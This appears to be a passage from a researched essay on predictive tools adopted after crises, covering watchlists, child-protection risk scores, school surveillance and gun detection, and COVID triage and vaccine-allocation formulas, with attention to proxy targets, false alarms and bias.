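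The largest recent change in the figures came from a new definition of the target. *12,000 suspected terrorists anticipated at US border in 2026* (Giaritelli, 2026) reports that US border officers were on course to encounter 12,292 "known or suspected terrorists" in 2026, sixteen times as many as before, because the Trump administration had designated drug cartels as terrorist organisations. A suspected cartel member may be dangerous but is unlikely to bomb an airliner, so the error costs that might justify a low threshold for suspected bombers don't automatically justify one for suspected cartel members. Judging the list by the number of suspects it flags would also make it appear sixteen times as effective.

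## Choosing what to predict when the tragedy is rare: child protection and school monitoring

The target is clearer in child protection than in counter-terrorism, where officials can stretch the definition of a terrorist. After a child dies, an agency wants to find the next child who will die. Such deaths are too rare for a model to learn much from, so designers usually predict something more common. Whether this substitute protects children depends on how closely it tracks the harm and on what staff do with the prediction.

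### 625 children for each death

Suppose one in every 10,000 children reported to an agency will die of abuse or neglect. A million reported children would include 100 who die. A very good tool might identify 80 of them by flagging the 5% of children it rates at highest risk, or 50,000 children. It would flag 625 children for each one it correctly identified. A flagged child would be 16 times as likely to die as the average reported child, but would still have a 99.8% chance of surviving.

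By the threshold formula for watchlists, a one in 625 chance of death easily justifies a second look at a child's file, but hardly justifies taking the child away. As many as half of the children who die from maltreatment had never come to the agency's attention, according to the Harvard Kennedy School Government Performance Lab's *Uncovering Opportunities to Keep Children Safe* (2024). If the share is half, even this very good tool would find only about 40% of all the children who die from maltreatment.

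Child protection tools have very few deaths to learn from. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose screening tool is probably the best studied, received 18 calls between 2010 and 2014 about children who were later killed or gravely injured by a parent, according to the magazine article *Can an Algorithm* (2018). With 18 cases and hundreds of facts about each family, many patterns will appear by chance. Training a model on a more common outcome can work better, even when deaths are the main concern. In one large city in the north-eastern United States, a model trained on severe harm, which happened to about 3% of investigated children within a year, predicted deaths better than a model trained on deaths.

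Agencies nonetheless tend to predict the rarest outcomes after a tragedy. Teixeira and Boyas (2017), in *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare*, interviewed American agencies, software suppliers and researchers for the federal health department. They found that agencies typically decided to predict severe harm because of a particular event that had attracted media attention. Some interviewees thought the technology would suit more common problems better.

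A test in Los Angeles was judged both a success and a failure. In 2014 the county finished testing a tool called Project AURA on past reports. It flagged 4,000 cases, of which 171 had ended in a death or another critical incident. *Supervisors Are Right to Push L.A. County on Replacing SDM*, in the Chronicle of Social Change, called this a spectacular success because the top 10% of scores included 76% of the deaths and severe injuries. Nash (2017), in *Examination of Using Structured Decision Making and Predictive Analytics*, a review for the county, said that so many false alarms could overwhelm the agency, which had dropped the project. The tool flagged about 23 cases for each critical incident, which is a good ratio if a flag leads to a supervisor's phone call but a poor one if it sends an investigator to the family's home.

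### Nine deaths in Hillsborough County

Between 2009 and 2011, nine children under the age of three died from maltreatment in Hillsborough County, Florida, which includes Tampa. One was a four-month-old who was thrown from a car on a motorway. Eight of the nine had open child protection cases and were living at home. The state replaced the organisation that ran the county's child welfare services with Eckerd, a non-profit, which took over in July 2012.

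Eckerd's staff studied the nine deaths and then read the files of all of the county's roughly 1,500 open cases. Lindert's testimony to Congress, *The Heroin Epidemic and Parental Substance Abuse* (2016), describes what they looked for. The families in which a child had died tended to have a very young child at home, young parents, an unmarried partner in the house, and a history of abuse, addiction or domestic violence. A software company, Mindshare Technology, built a model that searched the county's records every day for cases like these. The resulting programme, Rapid Safety Feedback, began in January 2013.

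A flag led to a review of the agency's work. A reviewer read the child's file and answered nine questions, such as whether the caseworker visited often enough to notice new dangers. If any answer was no, the reviewer called the caseworker and the supervisor that day, agreed on a response with them, and later checked that they had carried it out. The Chronicle of Social Change's *Los Angeles Eyes Florida’s Child Fatality Prevention System* reported a load of about 175 children a quarter. This design works well for a rare outcome because the population is small and most false alarms take up only some staff time.

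But the questions cover only whether the agency is doing enough to keep the child safe, not whether it is doing too much. Eckerd also left out questions about permanency, meaning whether a child will have a stable long-term home. Bryan Lindert, its quality director, said there might have been 10 or 20 of those, "but we had to get disciplined". A review could therefore end with a child's removal without assessing the harm to permanency, although courts and caseworkers still had to consider it.

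Eckerd reported no maltreatment deaths among children in the programme over the next three years. A Los Angeles commission, which wanted the county to adopt the programme after a child died there, called this a "100 percent reduction in child fatalities". That figure depends on which deaths are counted. Four infants died in Hillsborough in 2015, but two died during investigations, which the sheriff's office handled, and investigators did not attribute the other two deaths to abuse or neglect.

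Luck could also explain much of the fall. If the county's usual rate were three deaths a year, as it was before Eckerd arrived, and deaths occurred independently, the chance of none in three years would be about one in 8,000. But the state intervened because no other county had seen so many deaths in so short a time, and a county picked at its worst moment will usually improve anyway. If the usual rate were one death a year, the chance of none in three years would be 5%, and at one every two years it would be 22%. A new organisation had also taken over the whole service, so nobody can credit the fall to the software alone.

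Eckerd was preparing to introduce the programme in Alaska, Connecticut, Illinois, Maine and Oklahoma while an independent evaluation was still under way. The Chronicle of Social Change's *Rapid Safety Feedback's Rapid Ascent* later reported that nine states besides Florida were working towards introducing it.

### Why Illinois gave it up

Illinois adopted the programme after its own series of child deaths. George Sheldon, who became director of the state's child welfare department in 2015, made it central to his promised reforms, according to the Chicago Tribune's *Data mining program designed to predict child abuse proves unreliable, DCFS says*. Sheldon had worked with Eckerd in Florida and gave it the contract without competitive bidding.

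The Illinois version covered far more children, giving every child who was the subject of an abuse allegation a score from 1 to 100 for the risk of death or severe injury within two years. Miller (2017), in *DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program*, quotes the Tribune's findings that more than 4,100 children had scores of 90 or above, which the department's records presented as a probability of 90% or more, and that 369 had a score of 100. If those probabilities had been right, at least 3,690 of the 4,100 would have died or suffered severe injuries. At the rate of one death per 10,000 in the example above, the 150,000 cases that Eckerd analysed would include 15 deaths.

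Eckerd Connects, as the organisation was by then called, replied that a score showed how closely a child's case resembled past cases, not how likely the child was to die. It had corrected the misleading wording after learning of it, and it pointed out that 4,100 was less than 3% of the cases. This is a fair defence of the ranking, since a tool can put children in a useful order even if its numbers make no sense as probabilities. But the alerts went to front-line caseworkers who had not been trained in the system, and a caseworker who reads that a child has a 95% chance of death or serious injury can't treat the alert as a suggestion to reread the file.

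The tool also missed children, including Semaj Crosby, a 17-month-old who died in April 2017 after at least ten investigations and had no high score. In December 2017 the new director, Beverly Walker, ended the programme because it "didn't seem to be predicting much". A couple of missed deaths can't show that the tool predicted poorly, since even a tool that catches 80% of deaths will miss one in five. Eckerd's reply did not give the more useful figure, which is the share of all deaths and severe injuries that occurred among the 4,100.

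Poor data were partly to blame. Route Fifty's *Illinois drops predictive analytics for at-risk children* (2017) lists data entry errors, missing information and rules that made the department erase allegations it judged unfounded. The Associated Press (2017) reported that, after ending the programme, the department considered seeking a change in the law so that it could keep unproven allegations. The change could help a predictive system miss fewer children at risk. In Nash's figures from Los Angeles, 167 children died after allegations that investigators had not substantiated, compared with 99 after substantiated ones. But those figures include only cases that ended badly, so they don't show how often an unproven allegation leads to harm. The change would also leave falsely accused parents with a record.

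### Predicting what the agency itself will do

In 2014 Allegheny County asked researchers to help it make better use of records it already held, rather than to respond to a particular death. Hotline staff have used the resulting Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. State law requires an investigation whenever someone reports abuse or severe neglect, but for most other reports the staff can decide whether to send an investigator. The tool helps them decide by turning the family's records into a score from 1 to 20.

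The tool's target is removal from home. The county's human services department (Allegheny County DHS, 2024) describes this as the probability that safety problems will be serious enough for a judge to order the child's removal within two years. Removal is common enough for a model to learn from. In the data behind the first version of the tool, 9% of reported children went into care within two years, 900 times the death rate in the example above.

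Removal, however, depends on what the agency and a court do. Suppose that two districts each have 1,000 reported children, of whom 50 are in serious danger. Investigators visit more homes in the first district and find 30 of the 50, but find only 15 in the second. Courts remove all the children the investigators find. A model trained on these removals will predict twice the risk for children in the first district, although the danger is the same in both. If the agency then sends more investigators there, the next year's removals will appear to confirm the model's predictions.

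Figures in Allegheny County DHS's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017) show how much the choice of proxy matters. Of the children whose cases staff chose to investigate, 13% later went into care, compared with 5% of those whose cases they closed. Judged by removals, staff had picked out the children at higher risk. But 53% of the children whose cases they closed were reported again within two years, compared with 45% of those whose cases they investigated, so judged by new reports, staff had picked the children at lower risk. An investigation can lead to a removal and may prevent a new report, so neither figure cleanly measures danger.

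Critics also say that the records reflect poverty. The ACLU's *Family Surveillance by Algorithm* (2021) argues that the child welfare system treats bad housing, low wages and poor healthcare as parents' personal failings. *AI Mismatches* (2025) notes a mismatch in timing, since the tool predicts a long-term outcome while hotline staff concentrate on whether the child is safe now.

One reply is to check the score against data the agency doesn't control. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, linked the scores from a similar tool in Colorado to hospital records that its developers had never seen. Children with higher scores had more hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment, across racial, sex and income groups. Hospital records have gaps, since some parents avoid doctors, but a model that had only learned the agency's habits would be unlikely to predict these visits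 so consistently.

Defenders also argue that people do badly without a tool. FREOPP's *Recognize* (2026), a think-tank report in favour of predictive analytics, says that staff must make life-altering judgements quickly, from partial records and with too many cases. Before Allegheny had the tool, staff there declined to investigate 27% of the families that the model would have rated riskiest and investigated 48% of those it would have rated safest. This comparison is somewhat circular, because it assumes that the model's ratings are right. The 18 calls that preceded a death or grave injury are better evidence. Staff dismissed eight of them, or 44%, compared with 52% of all the reports they could choose to dismiss over roughly the same years. With only 18 calls one can't be sure, but staff seem to have done little better than chance on them.

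### A trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills also ran a randomised trial, which is the best evidence so far on whether such a tool helps children. From November 2020 to March 2022, teams of about five social workers in a large Colorado county met each weekday to decide which reported families to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal into foster care within two years. A score of 20 corresponded to a 48% chance of removal. The model used the family's history but not the new allegation, which the team heard before seeing any score.

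The trial included 4,681 children. The table compares later hospital visits by children whose teams could see the score with visits by the other children. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect.

| Hospital visits | Change when the team could see the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries | −21% | 0.068 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | −44% | 0.063 |
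| Urgent admissions | −13% | 0.112 |
| Assault or self-harm | −34% | 0.142 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | −12% | 0.335 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | −16% | 0.585 |
| All six combined in one index | 0.05 standard deviations lower | 0.046 |

The fall in injuries amounts to one fewer admission for about every 29 children. The result for any single measure could be due to chance, but all six moved in the same direction. Grimon and Mills chose the six measures in advance but not the method of combining them into an index, so the index is slightly weaker evidence than its p-value suggests. When a fault stopped teams from seeing a score they should have had, the children did no better than those in the comparison group, as one would expect if the score itself helped.

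The teams achieved this without following the score. They investigated about the same share of families as before, and no more of the high-scoring ones. Their notes suggest that with the score, they no longer had to search through a family's history and could focus more on what had changed and whether a visit would help. Grimon and Mills estimate that requiring teams to investigate every family above some score would probably have produced worse results.

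The social workers treated the proxy as one piece of information and still cared about everything else, unlike Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot. A county would lose that protection if it judged its staff by how often they agreed with the score.

Staff elsewhere seem equally independent. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored middling scores, noticed very high or very low ones, and seldom changed a decision to match the score. This limits both the harm from a bad target and the benefit from a sound one.

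The evidence on racial disparities is more encouraging than critics expected, but limited. In the Colorado comparison group, Black children with below-median scores were 60 percentage points more likely to face an investigation than other children with similar scores. When teams could see the score, the gap nearly disappeared. But the trial included only about 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23. The tool also appeared to shrink the gaps in hospital visits between disadvantaged children and others by half or more, but this could easily be due to chance. An earlier draft reported a highly significant result because of a software error, which Grimon and Mills have since corrected.

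Allegheny County commissioned Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023). The county DHS's summary, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023), reports that racial differences in outcomes narrowed after the tool was introduced, and may have disappeared for removals. Other policies changed at the same time, so the tool may not account for all of the narrowing. These results make it hard to argue that a model trained on biased records must widen disparities, but they don't establish that it will narrow them.

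### Who pays for each mistake

Wrongly dismissing a report harms the child, and the family often never learns that anyone made a report. The mistake is common, and Grimon and Mills calculate that most California children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated. An unwarranted investigation can also do harm, because it can be intrusive and traumatic for parents and children. About 37% of American children are the subject of an investigation before adulthood, so even a modest harm to each is large in total.

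Training a model to predict removals obscures two kinds of mistake. A low score counts as correct for a child who stays at home and is badly injured, and a high score counts as correct for a child whom a court removes needlessly. The model can therefore become more accurate at predicting removals while both groups of children do worse.

Agencies are held responsible mainly for the reports they dismiss. Agencies told Teixeira and Boyas that scores might make staff more risk-averse and increase the number of children in foster care, especially if the agency had few services to offer families. Grimon and Mills detected no change in removals, but their trial was too small to rule one out, with only about a 20% chance of detecting a 15% change.

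A correct risk score helps a child only if staff act on it. Nash's review followed the death in August 2016 of Yonatan, an 11-year-old in Los Angeles. The county's older tool, which predicts whether a family will be the subject of another report, had rated his family high-risk in four investigations. Staff had not substantiated the allegations, and the county rarely opened a case when allegations were unsubstantiated. In Nash's sample of cases that ended badly, 167 children had a high or very high score but an unsubstantiated allegation, and staff had opened a case for only five of them. A rule that families with high scores be offered help would have done more for those children than changing what the tool predicts. In 2021 the county began a pilot in three offices that used a new model to give investigators more support on high-stakes investigations, according to Los Angeles County DCFS's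 *The Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Pilot* (2022).

### Monitoring what pupils write

For any one school, a shooting is even rarer than a death among children known to an agency. Most schools that buy software to prevent shootings have never had one and are reacting to attacks elsewhere, so they are less clear examples of crisis-prompted deployment than Hillsborough. Like child protection agencies, they need a proxy for the event they want to prevent, and many use pupils' words.

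Gaggle, one of the main products, scans what pupils write and store in their school accounts. Software picks out worrying material, the company's staff review it, and school officials receive an alert. In some districts, alerts also go to the police. Lawrence Public Schools, a Kansas district that used Gaggle, listed self-harm, depression, drug use, bullying and credible threats of violence among the things Gaggle looks for. This broad target produces many more true alerts than a search for future gunmen would. But a district can't tell from finding a depressed pupil whether the software can prevent a shooting.

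Companies rarely publish how often their alerts are wrong. Lurye (2025) obtained records of more than 1,200 alerts over ten months in Lawrence for an Associated Press investigation, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*. School officials had judged almost two-thirds of the alerts to be non-issues, including over 200 set off by homework. One pupil set off an alert by editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, an investigation by the Associated Press and the Seattle Times, reported that nearly 2,200 pupils in Vancouver, Washington, about a tenth of the district, were the subject of an alert in a single year.

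The finding that a third of alerts concern something real can't be compared directly with the figure of 625 flags for each death, because an official can judge an alert worth having without finding that the pupil would otherwise have died. Lawrence officials say that the software detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and some of those pupils may well be alive because of it. But the evidence of lives saved consists of such reports, because nobody has compared similar schools with and without the software the way Grimon and Mills compared families.

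Defenders also ask what schools would use instead. Lawrence's older filter, which looked for keywords without context, produced 546,572 detections after Gaggle arrived, most of them false, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has inundated district*. Some false alarms also do little harm. A counsellor in Vancouver said false alarms gave her a chance to meet pupils she might not otherwise have met.

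Some alerts have serious consequences for the child. In August 2023 a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee, whose friends had been teasing her about her tan by calling her Mexican, wrote in a school chat that "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's". Gaggle's software monitored the school's accounts, and a new state law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Police arrested her that morning. According to her family, officers strip-searched her and she spent the night in a cell. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Gaggle's chief executive said that the school had misused the product, which was meant to catch problems before they reached the police. The software's threshold may have been suitable when an alert led to a talk with a counsellor, but under the new law an alert could lead to an arrest.

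Alerts about suicide can also lead to pupils being hospitalised against their will. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. This may have saved some pupils' lives, but a lawyer for the Southern Poverty Law Center told Lurye that many children remember it as traumatic and damaging. The district would have to follow up the 72 cases to learn which was more common. Benjamin Boudreaux, an AI ethics researcher quoted in Newsday, argued that more alerts will not prevent suicides in schools that lack counsellors.

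### Looking for guns on camera

Gun detection software looks for something much closer to the feared event. The Omnilert system in Baltimore County, Maryland, has analysed footage from more than 7,000 school cameras since 2023, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School*. When the software detects what looks like a gun, people check the image. A visible gun is a better sign of danger than an angry sentence, and a person can usually confirm or dismiss it within seconds. But the cameras can't detect a gun in a bag, and with so many cameras, some false alarms are inevitable. If each camera produced only one false alarm every ten years, the district would still get about 700 a year, or about two a day.

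On 20 October 2025, a pupil named Taki Allen was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice when the software mistook the bag for a gun. The district's security staff looked at the image and cancelled the alert, but the principal did not know this, and police were soon on their way. Officers pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him. The Baltimore Banner reported that they found only the bag. "The first thing I was wondering was, was I about to die?" Allen said afterwards, in an interview that KVIA quoted.

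Omnilert blamed the lighting, the bag's colouring and how Allen had held it. It insisted that the system had "functioned as intended", a phrase that Education Week's *Handcuffed for Eating Doritos* (2025) found alarming. The claim is true if the company's measure of success is that software spots a possible gun and a person quickly checks it. That measure leaves out what happened to Allen, whose risk of being shot by mistake came entirely from the response to the alert.

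The district and the police reviewed the incident, and officials said that staff needed retraining. Retraining was a reasonable place to start, because the check had worked but the message had not got through. Hoodline's *False Alarm at Parkville High School Questions AI Security* (2025) reported that another Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School, in the same county, a few weeks later. Officers moved the pupils, searched the grounds and found no weapon.

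## Rationing under pressure: triage tools in the COVID-19 pandemic

When a hospital runs short of ventilators, every patient waiting for one is in danger, and doctors must use triage, which means ranking patients to decide who is treated first and who may be refused. As COVID-19 spread in early 2020, American states and hospitals wrote triage rules or hurriedly revised old ones. If frightening events tend to narrow objectives, the objectives of these rules should be narrow too. But doctors, officials and disability groups also debated the rules publicly, which is hardly possible with a secret watchlist.

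### What a shortage decides

A hospital normally has many aims, such as curing people, relieving pain and preventing illness. A shortage of one resource pushes most of them aside. If ventilators are scarce, the obvious thing to measure is whether a patient who needs one now would survive with it until leaving hospital a few weeks later. A hospital could choose a different outcome, time horizon or group of patients, but it would have to explain why.

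A triage tool could also be counting the wrong resource. In *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19*, Emanuel, Persad and colleagues (2020) estimated that the United States had about 62,000 full-featured ventilators, 98,000 basic ones and at least 10,000 in a national stockpile, or about 170,000 in all. They expected trained staff to run out first. US hospitals employed about 76,000 respiratory therapists. If they worked in three shifts and each cared for four patients, the limit under California law, they could treat about 100,000 patients a day. A plan based on the number of ventilators would therefore have overestimated capacity by about 70%.

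### From blood tests to a place in the queue

Crisis standards of care are the rules a hospital follows when a disaster makes its usual level of care impossible. The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Interim Guidance on Critical Care Resources Allocation for Direct-Service IHS Hospitals* (2021) is a short example for hospitals that serve Native Americans. The hospital's chief executive first has to establish that staff can't find more supplies or safely transfer patients elsewhere. A team of three to five people then ranks the patients. Nobody on the team may be treating any of them, so that doctors don't have to choose between their own patients and someone else's.

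Most American standards base the ranking on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA. Staff give a patient 0 to 4 points for each of six things:

- oxygen in the blood, for the lungs;
- blood pressure, for the heart and circulation;
- creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail;
- bilirubin, which builds up when the liver fails;
- platelets, which help blood to clot;
- the Glasgow Coma Scale, a test of whether the patient can open their eyes, speak and move on request.

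The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score runs from 0 to 24, and a higher score means a sicker patient. The standards then group scores into priority bands. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) describes three systems that many states and hospitals copied.

| Priority | Pennsylvania | New York | Maryland |
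|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0–5 | 0–7 | 0–8 |
| Second | 6–8 | 8–11 | 9–11 |
| Third | 9–11 | 12 or more | 12–14 |
| Fourth | 12 or more | – | 15 or more |

The Pennsylvania and Maryland systems also lower the priority of some patients with serious chronic illnesses.

A triage tool needs a tie-breaker for patients in the same band. Emanuel and colleagues recommend a lottery for patients with similar prospects. First-come, first-served treatment would favour people who live near a hospital and penalise those who fell ill later because they had followed public health advice.

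The last step is reassessment. After a trial period on the ventilator, staff may score a patient again and, if the patient hasn't improved, give the machine to someone with better prospects. Emanuel and colleagues accept this, provided patients know on admission that it could happen, but expect it to traumatise the staff who have to do it.

### Three patients and one ventilator

In a hypothetical case, three patients need the same ventilator, and each will die without it. Ana is 72. Ben is 45 and has a neuromuscular disease that will shorten his life but doesn't affect his chance of surviving this illness. Carla is 30 and the sickest of the three.

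| | SOFA score | Chance of surviving to discharge | Further years of life if they survive | Expected years gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 80% | 10 | 8 |
| Ben | 7 | 70% | 15 | 10.5 |
| Carla | 8 | 50% | 48 | 24 |

A rule that maximises survival to discharge ranks the three patients in the order Ana, Ben, Carla. A rule that maximises years of life reverses that order. A lottery gives each patient a one-in-three chance of being drawn first, and might produce the order Ben, Carla, Ana.

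The first rule saves an expected 0.8 lives and 8 years of life, and the second saves 0.5 lives and 24 years. A lottery, which gives everyone the same chance, saves an average of 0.67 lives and 14 years. It therefore saves about one fewer life than the first rule for every seven or eight ventilators.

Ben's position shows why disability groups object to counting years. Without his disease he could expect another 35 years, which would give him 24.5 expected years and put him ahead of Carla. He loses first place because of a condition that does not affect how well the ventilator would work.

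The bands matter as much as the principle. If we ignore the provisions on chronic illness, Ana gets the ventilator under Pennsylvania's cut-offs, Ana and Ben draw lots under New York's, and all three patients enter the lottery under Maryland's. All three systems aim to save the most lives, but a wider band gives more weight to equal access, whether or not its designers intended that.

### How well the score ranks patients

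A real hospital doesn't know its patients' chances of survival, and SOFA predicts them poorly. Its designers meant it for monitoring intensive care patients with sepsis, not for rationing. Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, tested it on 7,660 patients who needed life support at 22 Midwestern hospitals between March 2020 and March 2022. They chose the sample so that about 90% of admissions had COVID, as in a severe surge.

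Their main measure is the chance that a score rates a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived. A coin toss would score 0.5. In the ten hospitals they kept back for testing, SOFA scored 0.54 and New York's bands scored 0.51. In the other twelve, the figures were 0.61 and 0.57. In some hospitals, then, the bands would have saved hardly more lives than a lottery, though they would have seemed much more scientific.

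SOFA was especially misleading about how risk varied with age. Among patients under 40, it predicted that 13% of episodes on life support would end in death or a move to hospice care, but only 5% did. Among those over 80, it predicted 14%, but the true figure was 31%. Adding age to the score raised its accuracy from 0.54 to 0.62, which is still not good.

Miller and colleagues also found evidence of racial bias in the records of 95,549 patients in intensive care at 118 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015. Black and White patients had the same median score, 4, and similar shares of each group fell into the top band, so comparing only who qualified would have shown little sign of bias. But in Pennsylvania's top band, 2.7% of Black patients' stays ended in death, compared with 3.8% of White patients' stays. The score overestimated the Black patients' risk of death. One likely reason is creatinine,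 which tends to be higher in Black patients than in White patients whose kidneys work equally well.

Miller and colleagues then raised the cut-offs for Black patients by two points, the increase needed for Black and White patients who qualified to have the same odds of dying. By that measure, in a severe shortage Pennsylvania's system would have wrongly passed over 15.6% of Black patients, New York's 9.0% and Maryland's 6.5%.

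These percentages may overstate the harm. The Black patients were nearly eight years younger on average. A group with many low-risk members has a low average death rate even if the score is accurate for members near the cut-off, who are the people a new cut-off affects. Before any adjustment, Black patients survived significantly more often at scores of 0 to 3 and at 5, but not at 6 or 7, where Pennsylvania's system would begin to turn them away. Fewer patients had those scores, though, so a real difference would have been harder to detect.

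Some bias is still likely. The difference shrank but did not disappear after adjustment for age, other illnesses and diagnosis. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* found that SOFA and two similar scores predicted too many deaths in every group, with the largest errors for Black and Hispanic patients. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19*, a study of 2,320 patients in Yale's hospital system, found that Black patients had higher odds of a score of 6 or more, which would have kept them out of Pennsylvania's top band.

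### Exclusions from before the pandemic

Some standards excluded people without scoring them. Alabama's emergency plan included criteria from 2010 that allegedly let hospitals deny ventilators to people with "profound mental retardation" or moderate to severe dementia, according to *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (2020), from HHS's Office for Civil Rights (OCR). On 8 April 2020 the state agreed to disown the criteria and to avoid similar exclusions and fixed age limits. On 16 April, HHS's *OCR Resolves Civil Rights Complaint Against Pennsylvania* (2020) announced that Pennsylvania had stopped automatically lowering the priority of people with particular disabilities. A coalition of disability advocates filed nearly a dozen such complaints, according to DREDF's *Resolution of Federal Civil Rights Complaint Raises the Bar* (2020).

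Later agreements changed the time horizon as well. In June, Tennessee dropped long-term life expectancy as a criterion and told providers to consider only the "risk of imminent mortality", according to HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Tennessee After it Revises its Triage Plans* (2020). Utah made a similar change in August and also stopped lowering the priority of patients who might need a ventilator for longer. Both states told hospitals not to reassign a ventilator that a patient had brought from home.

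They also told hospitals to adjust their scoring for patients with disabilities. The Glasgow Coma Scale treats an inability to speak clearly as a sign of brain injury, but people with cerebral palsy may never have spoken clearly. Suppose Ben's disease slurred his speech and this raised his score from 7 to 9. He would fall out of New York's top band and lose his place in the draw with Ana, though his chance of survival would be the same.

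The office closed all four cases without finding anyone liable, so no one ruled that the old standards were illegal. The dates of the standards fit poorly with the claim that crises narrow objectives, because Alabama's criteria were ten years old and the Utah complaint concerned guidelines from 2018 as well as a 2020 annex. Officials had written some of the harshest provisions before the pandemic, which then prompted advocates to read them and the federal government to act within days. Pennsylvania's were interim pandemic guidelines, so haste may have played a larger part there.

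### Tools that hospitals used

Many of these standards probably never decided anyone's treatment. Utah's governor said in HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Utah After it Revised Crisis Standards of Care* (2020) that he did not expect to use the new version. None of the 22 hospitals that Hermsen and colleagues studied activated crisis standards or ran out of ventilators. Idaho activated its standards statewide in September 2021, but activation covers many measures short of refusing someone a ventilator, such as treating patients in converted rooms. The percentages of Black patients passed over therefore describe what the rules would have done if hospitals had applied them.

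Hospitals used software that predicts which patients are about to get worse. The best-known example is the Epic Deterioration Index, made by Epic, whose sepsis tool missed two-thirds of cases. At least 100 American hospital systems use the index, according to *Augmenting existing deterioration indices with chest radiographs to predict clinical deterioration*, and it updates each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Epic had developed it on patients without COVID, and the pandemic prompted researchers to test whether it also worked for patients with COVID.

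The index did fairly well with COVID. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* tested it on 607 hospital stays by COVID patients and reported an accuracy of 0.80 on the same scale as before, falling to 0.74 for predictions at least 24 hours ahead. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* cites a 2021 study by Singh with a similar result, 0.79. At the threshold that study used, the index flagged only 39% of the COVID patients who deteriorated, but 74% of its flags were correct. The review advises caution because the study included only COVID patients, but this is a weakness only when judging the index on patients in general.

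A threshold chosen before the pandemic could be wrong during it. In the 607-stay study, COVID patients deteriorated in 20.6% of stays, compared with 4.2% on ordinary wards. Suppose a tool flags half of the patients who will deteriorate and a tenth of those who won't. Then 18% of its flags would be correct on ordinary wards and 56% among COVID patients. Nurses who had learned to ignore most flags before 2020 would have had to stop doing so.

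These studies measure how well the index predicted, not whether using it changed who got a bed or improved patients' outcomes. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023) found that the index's performance was acceptable when each of its five million predictions was judged separately, but poor when it was judged once per hospital stay. The index also performed worse for American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

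Researchers built many new models for COVID itself, and these were generally worse. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, began a review in the BMJ that they updated as new models appeared. *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19* reports that, by July 2020, every model in the review for predicting deaths had a high risk of bias in at least one respect. Bias here means a flaw in the data or methods that could make a model look more accurate than it is. Haste probably contributed, but inaccurate prediction is a different problem from a narrow objective, because it harms everyone who relies on it.

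### Stanford's vaccine list

In December 2020 Stanford Medicine used a formula to decide which staff would get its first 5,000 doses of COVID vaccine. Only seven of about 1,300 residents (doctors in training) made the list, though many residents were treating COVID patients every day. *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* (Ross and Brodwin, 2020) reported that administrators and others working from home were near the front of the queue. In a letter quoted by Michigan Public (2020), the chief residents complained that the hospital had chosen senior faculty who had seen no patients in person since March.

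People wrote the formula's rules by hand. Staff could earn up to 3.48 points, based on their age, their job and state health guidelines, according to the AI Incident Database. Residents earned fewer points because they were young. A chief resident wrote in an email, described in Talking Points Memo's *Only Seven of Stanford's First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents*, that residents also had no assigned "location" to enter in the calculation, presumably because they rotate between departments.

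Stanford did not explain the error in detail, but outside experts thought the formula had left out people's actual exposure to the virus. Adding exposure may not have been enough to fix it. In an invented example, a 68-year-old doctor working from home has a 2% chance of infection before the next vaccine delivery, and a 30-year-old resident on a COVID ward has a 20% chance. Infection kills one in 100 people of the doctor's age and one in 5,000 of the resident's. If the aim is to prevent deaths among staff, the doctor still comes first, because vaccinating the doctor prevents five times as many expected deaths (0.0002 against 0.00004). The resident comes first only if the aim is to prevent infections, where the advantage is ten to one. Stanford also needed to count the patients a resident might infect and those who would go without care if residents fell ill.

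Nine months earlier, Emanuel and colleagues had given that reason for vaccinating front-line staff first. The University of California's hospital in San Francisco convened a group that gave priority to employees with the most patient contact, including janitors, according to Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line*. Andrew Beam, a Harvard epidemiologist quoted by Ross and Brodwin, said Stanford could have found the fault by collecting employees' details and checking the resulting list before using it.

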